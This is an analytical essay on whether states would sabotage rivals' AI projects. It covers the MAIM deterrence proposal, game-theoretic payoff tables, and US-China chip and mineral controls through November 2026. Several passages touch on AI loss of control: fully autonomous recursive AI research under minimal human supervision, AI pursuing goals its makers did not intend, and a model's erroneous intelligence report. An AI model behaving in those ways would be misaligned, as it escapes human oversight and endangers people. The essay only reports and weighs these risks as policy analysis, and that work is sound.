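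Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme gained time but did not settle the dispute. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand machines for enriching uranium, but Iran replaced them. The sabotage may have helped Washington persuade Israel not to bomb Iran at the time, but sanctions and negotiations also helped delay an attack. The 2015 agreement limiting Iran's programme depended on those negotiations, and the United States left it in 2018.

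In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. The United States and Israel attacked again in early 2026. This time the conflict spread to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The 2025 strikes did not prevent another round of fighting within a year. They may have made it more likely, because they left the dispute unsettled and showed that the attackers could bomb Iran with tolerable losses.

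Schram uses American policy toward Iraq to illustrate the benefits and dangers of hassling. From 1991, limited operations gave the United States an alternative to invading. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, American and British forces bombed Iraqi military sites for four days. Schram argues that this limited response encouraged Saddam Hussein to keep resisting inspections before the United States invaded in 2003, because he expected more air strikes at worst.

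Some direct evidence supports this argument. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, and that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. An adviser had predicted on tape that the Americans would use aircraft instead of troops because of their experience in Somalia. But Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at precision bombing. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 also made American leaders more willing to invade, so the bombing of 1998 was a poor guide to what they would do in 2003.

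Russia's limited operations in Ukraine from 2014, another of Schram's original cases, were meant to weaken a neighbour that was moving closer to the West. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, after the paper appeared, so those operations postponed a larger war at best.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The closest precedent for a rivalry between great powers may be China's nuclear programme. American officials considered attacking it in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. They decided to accept the programme rather than attack it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

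### Would states attack each other's AI projects?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already had AGI would know more about its value, and could perhaps use it to make the attack more effective. In the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they compare the chances of "preventive attacks" instead of "preventive war". The new term is broader and can include limited strikes.

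Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes from the final version in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger.

The first three variables appear in the worked example as the 15-point fall, the 9 points that sabotage removes, and the costs of sabotage and war. The fourth is fixed, because the example has the rising state always use its new strength. If the declining state put the chance of that at only 40%, it would count the 15-point fall as 6 points. Waiting would then be worth up to 4.89, and the declining state would not attack even without sabotage.

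Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this some support. It reports on a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which also guard against acting on a mistake.

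Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war, but they might also neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

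Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks harder by spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres, with spare capacity in case some fail. In Schram's terms, this could remove limited sabotage as an alternative to war. Suppose stronger defences meant sabotage could cut the 15-point fall only to 10 points. If war would destroy 20% of the benefits, sabotage would be worth 4.55 and the declining state would go to war. If war would destroy 90%, the state would accept the shift. Protecting data centres is therefore safer when both countries have second-strike forces, which make war more destructive.

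A saboteur also needs to know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. Syria's reactor was a single building that Israel could watch, whereas AI progress depends partly on methods that a laboratory can keep secret. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. It recommends that the American government rehearse deciding whether and how to step in before China reaches AGI.

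A government that suspects a secret project may prefer limited sabotage to war because sabotage would do less harm if the suspicion proved wrong. But sabotage can also create misunderstandings. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its strength and might refuse a settlement it would otherwise have accepted. Secrecy spared Syria from pressure to retaliate, but here it would make bargaining harder.

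In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats sabotage as an alternative to cooperation. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The illustrative payoffs below have this structure, with the American payoff first.

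| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and end up with 1. This equilibrium isn't coercive, because neither side is holding back for fear of the other's response. It would become coercive if each country also refrained from bombing the other's data centres because it expected retaliation.

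Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps cooperation because each side can punish the other later. One possible explanation is that a state with a decisive lead would no longer have to fear punishment.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to more states or groups, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the table, suppose these added dangers lower a country's payoff from racing and sabotage by 2. Sabotage is then worth 2 against a cooperative rival and −1 against a hostile one, so cooperating is better in both cases. This can change a government's policy only if its leaders believe in the dangers as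 well as in AGI's power, and leaders who believe only in its power would have the strongest reason to attack.

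## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage might keep the peace if a state gave up a dangerous AI project because it expected a rival to wreck it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the proposal appeared.

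Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would disable a state's superintelligence project before it was finished, because they would feel threatened whether it succeeded or failed. The only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way around their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too, and a promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure them about either threat.

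The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. AI systems would design their own successors at machine speed, so a lead of a few months could become enormous. People would also be doing the least supervision when the risk of losing control was highest.

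A worried rival would move up an escalation ladder. It could begin with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the racing state a chance to stop and shows it what its rival objects to.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to make this standoff less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke them. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres running ordinary consumer services.

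### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff that rested on second-strike forces. MAIM works quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival considers too dangerous |
| What the rival does | Retaliates after the attack | Disables the project before it is finished |
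| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| How long it must work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's restraint |

The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the standard response. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

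Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable: an unmistakable trigger, visible warning, a known attacker, retaliatory forces that survive, near-certain damage, weapons that stay under control, and a shared understanding of the other six. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks the trigger, the visible warning, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and they consider the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. Their reply removes the need for a known attacker, but prevention requires visibility and an effective attack at least as much as retaliation does.

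In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates two claims about MAIM. The descriptive claim is that the threat or use of sabotage will stop a state from developing superintelligence on its own, and the policy claim is that governments should try to bring this about. Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three steps, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

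| Step | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China's sabotage then delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may continue in protected data centres |

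Each estimate assumes that the previous steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all three, about 25%. Adding ten points to each estimate would raise the result to 39%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15%. Delaney's second step requires actual attacks, so the calculation leaves out cases in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing.

### Could a rival see the project coming?

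Satellites can find large data centres, and governments can estimate how many chips a country has bought, but these are imperfect signs of progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, points out that better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said its low cost had surprised them. Progress is also harder to track because the work is spread over many laboratories. Monitoring may itself look hostile, since a spy who tracks a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

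Poor visibility may cause a government to miss a real breakthrough, or to see a bid for superintelligence in a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90% of the real bids but also 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct.

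AI can also introduce errors. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model that spring to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as his personal view, David Abecassis argues that this last point is circular, because a state that needs inspections to see a project can't credibly threaten to sabotage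 it. The state would have to threaten something else, which would be closer to ordinary blackmail.

Missed breakthroughs count against MAIM as a description of how states behave, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. False alarms are consistent with that description, since states may well sabotage each other by mistake, but they are a reason not to adopt MAIM as a policy. Each false alarm would do more harm if a government had committed to acting on its warnings.

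### What would trigger an attack?

Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. He doubts that a ban on fully automated AI research meets these conditions. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, and its developers can improve it further after training.

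AI agents already do a growing share of the research work at OpenAI. If the human share keeps shrinking, no particular day will mark the start of fully autonomous research, and a state could reach it by salami tactics, taking steps that are each too small to provoke sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. The United States has suggested that it might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has brought down the country's power grid. They add that if talks didn't make a state's limits clear, its first acts of sabotage would.

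The power grid is weak evidence for deterrence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. It is also an imperfect comparison, because every government knows that wrecking another country's grid is a hostile act, whereas training a better model is normal business. A racing state could therefore unknowingly pass the point at which its rival would respond with sabotage.

An unclear threshold wouldn't stop a frightened government from acting, so by itself it is mainly an objection to MAIM as a policy. It becomes an objection to MAIM as a description if progress is so gradual that no government is ever frightened enough to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance will give one country complete dominance.

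Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a limit would hold back useful AI, and states would have to accept it well before superintelligence looked close.

### How reliable would sabotage have to be?

A state that stops its project under threat loses the project, just as it would if sabotage succeeded, so a determined state may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised this objection in an earlier RAND critique.

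A simple calculation shows when the threat would still work. Let *G* be what a state would gain by completing the project, and *K* what it would lose from successful sabotage beyond the project itself, such as wasted money or wider damage. If sabotage succeeds with probability *m*, racing is worth (1 − *m*)*G* − *mK*, compared with 0 for stopping. The threat deters the state if

*m* > *G* / (*G* + *K*).

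| Case | Gain from success | Extra loss from sabotage | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur destroys only the project | 10 | 1 | 91% of the time |
| Saboteur also does wider damage | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Wider damage is severe | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Racing state fears losing control of its AI | 2 | 1 | 67% |

A state can deter an act by threatening to make it fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening to inflict harm in response (deterrence by punishment). MAIM begins as denial, but if sabotage isn't reliable enough, the saboteur has to rely on punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate.

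He doubts that sabotage would be reliable. Developers can restart damaged training from an earlier saved copy, and Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian machines within its reach. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move the work underground or divide it among distant sites.

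Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects depend on huge, exposed data centres and fragile supplies of chips. Protecting them would take time and money that a state could otherwise spend on research. They also say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because the threat could steer that state away from the riskiest methods, and a decision to protect its data centres against sabotage would reveal its intentions. But a state might protect its data centres simply because it feared thieves or unprovoked attack.

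Partial damage could still delay a project substantially. If an attack disabled 80% of a project's computing and the owner couldn't replace it, a three-month training run would take 15 months. That delay is enough to help a close rival catch up, but a state far behind would only gain time. Dispersed and hardened computing is therefore a strong objection to the claim that MAIM would produce lasting restraint. It is a weaker objection to the narrower prediction that rivals will hassle each other, slowing each other's projects without deterring them.

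### Who would attack a nuclear power?

An open attack on American data centres could lead to war with the United States, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of that war. They note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Most people also regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

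Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the one practising coercion, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger, just as attitudes changed toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The critical risk introduced earlier depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose China values stopping the American project at 0 and nuclear war at −100. If it expects a completed project to leave it at −50, it would accept up to a 50% chance of nuclear war to prevent that. If it expects −2, it would accept at most a 2% chance. A threat of open attack is therefore believable only if the attacker's leaders are convinced that superintelligence would ruin their country, and the other side knows they believe this.

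The United States would have its own reasons to give way. Delaney thinks American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. But Washington might take a Chinese warning for a bluff, or refuse to be seen giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests it could avoid humiliation by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its AI projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated form of MAIM. A rival that believed the promise would probably not attack openly, and MAIM would then not describe the situation accurately. Covert interference is more plausible because the victim may not know whom to punish. But if the victim mistakes the damage for an accident, it won't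 learn that anyone wants it to stop its project.

### A faster race or an earlier attack

Fear of sabotage could also make a state hurry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would therefore watch the other closely and be ready to act on ambiguous signs, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Arnold, if China thinks that the United States suspects it of being close to superintelligence, it may expect sabotage and strike the American projects first.

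Hendrycks and Khoja say these pressures come from superintelligence itself. They argue that without MAIM, states would still fear each other's projects but would have no agreed escalation ladder, talks about limits or inspections. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of slowing or copying its rivals.

How much the threat of sabotage deters racing depends on how reliable the sabotage is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the view, which it rejects, that states are trapped in a race. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose a state that holds back can sabotage a lone racer. If the sabotage works, the racer gets 0 and the other state gets 3.

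| Chance that sabotage works | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Race | Race |
| 25% to 67% | Hold back | Race |
| Above 67% | Hold back | Hold back |

Deterrence can work here with less reliable sabotage than in the earlier calculation, because a state that holds back gets its rival's restraint in return. But in the middle range, each state holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, and suspicion of a secret project could restart the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence.

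If fear of sabotage speeds up the race, MAIM incorrectly describes how states behave, because the threat doesn't restrain them. The danger of an early attack, however, arises only if states take the threat seriously, so MAIM could be a disastrous policy even if the description were accurate.

### The danger of a long wait

Sarah Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous part of the race. Her essay in a RAND collection draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another that can't tell them from preparations for attack. She sees the same uncertainty behind the Cold War crises up to 1962.

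Kreps concludes that faster progress could be safer if rivals could monitor it. Published test results, estimates of how much computing a project uses, and audits of hardware and energy use would be enough for governments to update their expectations, though she doesn't expect companies to publish their models' designs. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

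Kreps's argument challenges MAIM, because threats that stop projects just short of superintelligence would prolong the period she considers most dangerous. But she and MAIM's supporters both want governments to see more of each other's work. Her argument is weakest in combining speed with openness. A state that hopes to win has a reason to hide its methods, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could end up at a disadvantage.

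Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed as a danger because companies under pressure cut corners on safety. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to being right, the ambiguous period will be shorter, but governments will also have less time to arrange inspections.

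### Has any government made the threat?

By late 2026 no government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or threatened to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, so secret plans may exist, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect them.

Leaders also did not seem to hold the beliefs that MAIM requires. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that American officials expected to stay ahead and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

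At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for discussing incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the White House's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI" throughout. The channel could help clear up a false alarm, but the announced terms do not name any AI project that either country would refuse to tolerate.

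The heads of several leading AI companies also called for slower development that month. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) attributes this to their own models' behavior and to fears of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. A slowdown for those reasons would not be evidence for MAIM, because the companies would be acting out of fear of their own systems rather than foreign sabotage.

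## Have chip and mineral controls produced a stable standoff?

Washington and Beijing have openly restricted each other's access to supplies needed for AI projects, but neither has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's projects. The United States limits sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China limits sales of minerals used in chips, motors and weapons. Since late 2025, both governments have suspended some of these measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. Whether the truce is a coercive bargaining equilibrium depends largely on why the two governments are holding back.

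### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how ordinary trade can give one state power over another. A state gains influence if it can stop trading with a partner that would suffer more from the break. How much the partner would suffer depends on how much it gains from the trade and how long it would need to find other buyers or suppliers. In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought much of southeastern Europe's farm produce, and by 1938 it took more than half of Bulgaria's exports. Germany could have managed without trading with Bulgaria, which would have struggled to sell its crops elsewhere.

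While Hirschman studied pairs of countries, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global finance, communications and manufacturing tend to grow around a few hubs because new users gain by joining where others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. A government can make little use of a hub without laws and officials that can control it.

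The table gives approximate shares of the supplies that matter most for AI hardware. The refining figure is from S&P Global, as cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The mining and gallium figures are US Geological Survey estimates.

| Supply | Main source | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced processor chips | Taiwan | About 90% of production |
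| Machines that print the finest chip features | ASML, in the Netherlands | All |
| Mined rare earths | China | About 70% in 2024 |
| Refined rare earths | China | 91% of capacity in 2024 |
| Gallium, used in some chips and radars | China | About 99% of primary production in 2024 |

The United States' power over chips comes from American companies such as Nvidia, which design most of the world's AI chips, and from the foreign direct product rule. This rule requires a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology, so it reaches factories in Taiwan. China's power over minerals is more direct, because the mines and refineries are on its own territory.

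The amount a country spends on a supply is a poor guide to the harm of losing it. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, yet a missing rare-earth magnet can stop a car factory. A rough measure of the harm is the monthly loss during a shortage multiplied by the number of months between the stockpile running out and a substitute arriving. If a shortage would cost $10 million a month, the stockpile lasts six months and replacement takes 24, the loss is $180 million. Doubling the stockpile and halving the replacement time would reduce the loss to zero.

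### Why leverage decays

Targets of economic pressure build stockpiles and pay for substitutes, so the power to harm them shrinks. Suppose one side's power to harm starts at 100 and falls by 20% a year, while the other's starts at 80 and falls by 10%. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate American or Chinese power. The two are equal when 100 × 0.8^*t* = 80 × 0.9^*t*, which gives

*t* = ln(100/80) / ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 1.9 years.

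| Years from now | First side's power to harm | Second side's power to harm | First side's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | −1 |
| 3 | 51 | 58 | −7 |
| 5 | 33 | 47 | −14 |

The first side has a reason to press its demands early, while it still has the advantage. But pressing hard leads the second side to spend more on substitutes. If pressure raised the first side's annual loss from 20% to 35%, its advantage would last only about eight months. The second side gains by waiting, so it has reason to keep talking and make small concessions. It also can't easily promise not to use its stronger position later, which is the commitment problem again.

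It is hard to tell which country is in which position. Chinese companies are replacing American chips at home, but they still can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of such a machine by 2025, though it had not yet made working chips. The US Defense Department agreed in July 2025 to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries take years to build.

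American leverage over chips can also recover. A ban on today's best chip loses its force once Chinese firms can match it, but the United States can then ban the next generation. China can't renew its leverage over rare earths in quite the same way because the minerals don't improve from year to year, although it can withhold improvements in refining and magnet-making.

### From the first controls to the Busan truce

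On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Washington named no Chinese concession that would end the controls, so in Schelling's terms they were closer to brute force than to coercion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), later controls had the same long-term purpose of limiting the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier AI.

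China responded cautiously at first. It began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in August 2023 and tightened its rules on graphite that December. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Tariffs then widened the dispute. By April 2025 President Trump had raised new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had answered with 125%. China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Washington had also restricted Nvidia's sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls, in April.

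In Geneva in May, the two governments cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The United States soon accused China of delaying mineral licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies. After talks in London in June, China approved more licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July, the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume. These exchanges were much more like coercive bargaining than the 2022 controls were, because each government was using a specific measure that it was willing to withdraw.

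A larger confrontation followed in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths and on foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign-made products were China's version of the US foreign direct product rule. China planned to review case by case any sales for advanced chipmaking or for AI with possible military uses. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

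Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In the central exchange described in Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), China would pause its sweeping new mineral controls and the United States, by Beijing's account, would roll back its wider restrictions on Chinese companies. Washington also dropped the additional 100% tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

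The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the American version of the terms. The United States would suspend the ownership rule for a year and halve the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China would suspend its October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year through 2028. These terms did not cover the original controls on advanced chips.

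The two governments never fully agreed about minerals. The White House expected China to issue general licences that would in practice remove the controls China had imposed since 2023. According to the South China Morning Post, Washington thought it had ended controls that included the April 2025 licensing rules. But EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that China's controls on seven heavy rare earths were still in force.

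### The truce in 2026

The first serious shock came when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind much of Trump's trade policy, which left Washington with a temporary 10% tariff on China in addition to those from his first term. Huld (2026) reports in *The Xi-Trump Summit* that, around the two countries' May meeting in Beijing, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he believed China would accept a return to the earlier rates under another law "as long as they don't go higher". China's Commerce Ministry likewise asked only that tariffs stay within the level agreed after Busan.

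China could have used the ruling to demand more. It may have held back because it valued the truce, but it may also have expected Washington to find another legal basis for the tariffs whatever China did. The summit did not extend the truce. Bessent said he was "not in a rush" because things were stable.

The two governments described the Beijing summit differently, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington announced that China would address shortages of rare earths, while Beijing defended its controls as lawful and said it would review applications for civilian use. Washington also announced $17 billion a year in farm purchases, a figure Beijing did not confirm. These differences let both leaders claim success but leave no shared standard for deciding whether either has broken a promise.

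Trivium China (2026) noted that neither government mentioned chip restrictions in its statement. The consultancy thought the summit's most important result might be a new Board of Trade, which could settle disputes quietly without waiting for the leaders to meet. The board held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November.

In September Xi visited Washington, and the two sides extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, the AI dialogue and a plan for a military agreement on crisis communication. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) adds that China agreed to buy American coal equal to about 2% of its coal imports in 2027 and 2028.

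The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States and China had agreed to leave some matters out of any future tariff dispute, according to Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The goods under discussion included American farm products and medical devices. This less noticed result resembles the limits that enemies have kept in wartime. Greer also said the talks did not cover the high-end American chips that need export licences.

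### Chip sales outside the truce

Washington had meanwhile unilaterally eased its chip controls. After the Busan summit, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip far more powerful than the H20. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

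China then limited the purchases. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had American licences but almost no chips were arriving. The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

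Hirschman's theory can explain why China would turn down chips that it had complained about not getting. Large purchases would have helped Chinese AI companies immediately but taken customers away from Chinese chipmakers, leaving the country more exposed to the next American ban. An offer to sell chips is therefore a weaker inducement than it appears, because Beijing also wants to be able to make them.

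Sales eventually grew. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

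Jensen Huang has been perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI chips to China.

### The curbs of November 2026

Days later, BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had negotiated the September extension of the truce. The officials behind the rule are therefore unlikely to have forgotten about the truce, although they may have misjudged how China would react.

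Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre would reach the threshold by providing these companies with roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres that share their work count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a project among several sites.

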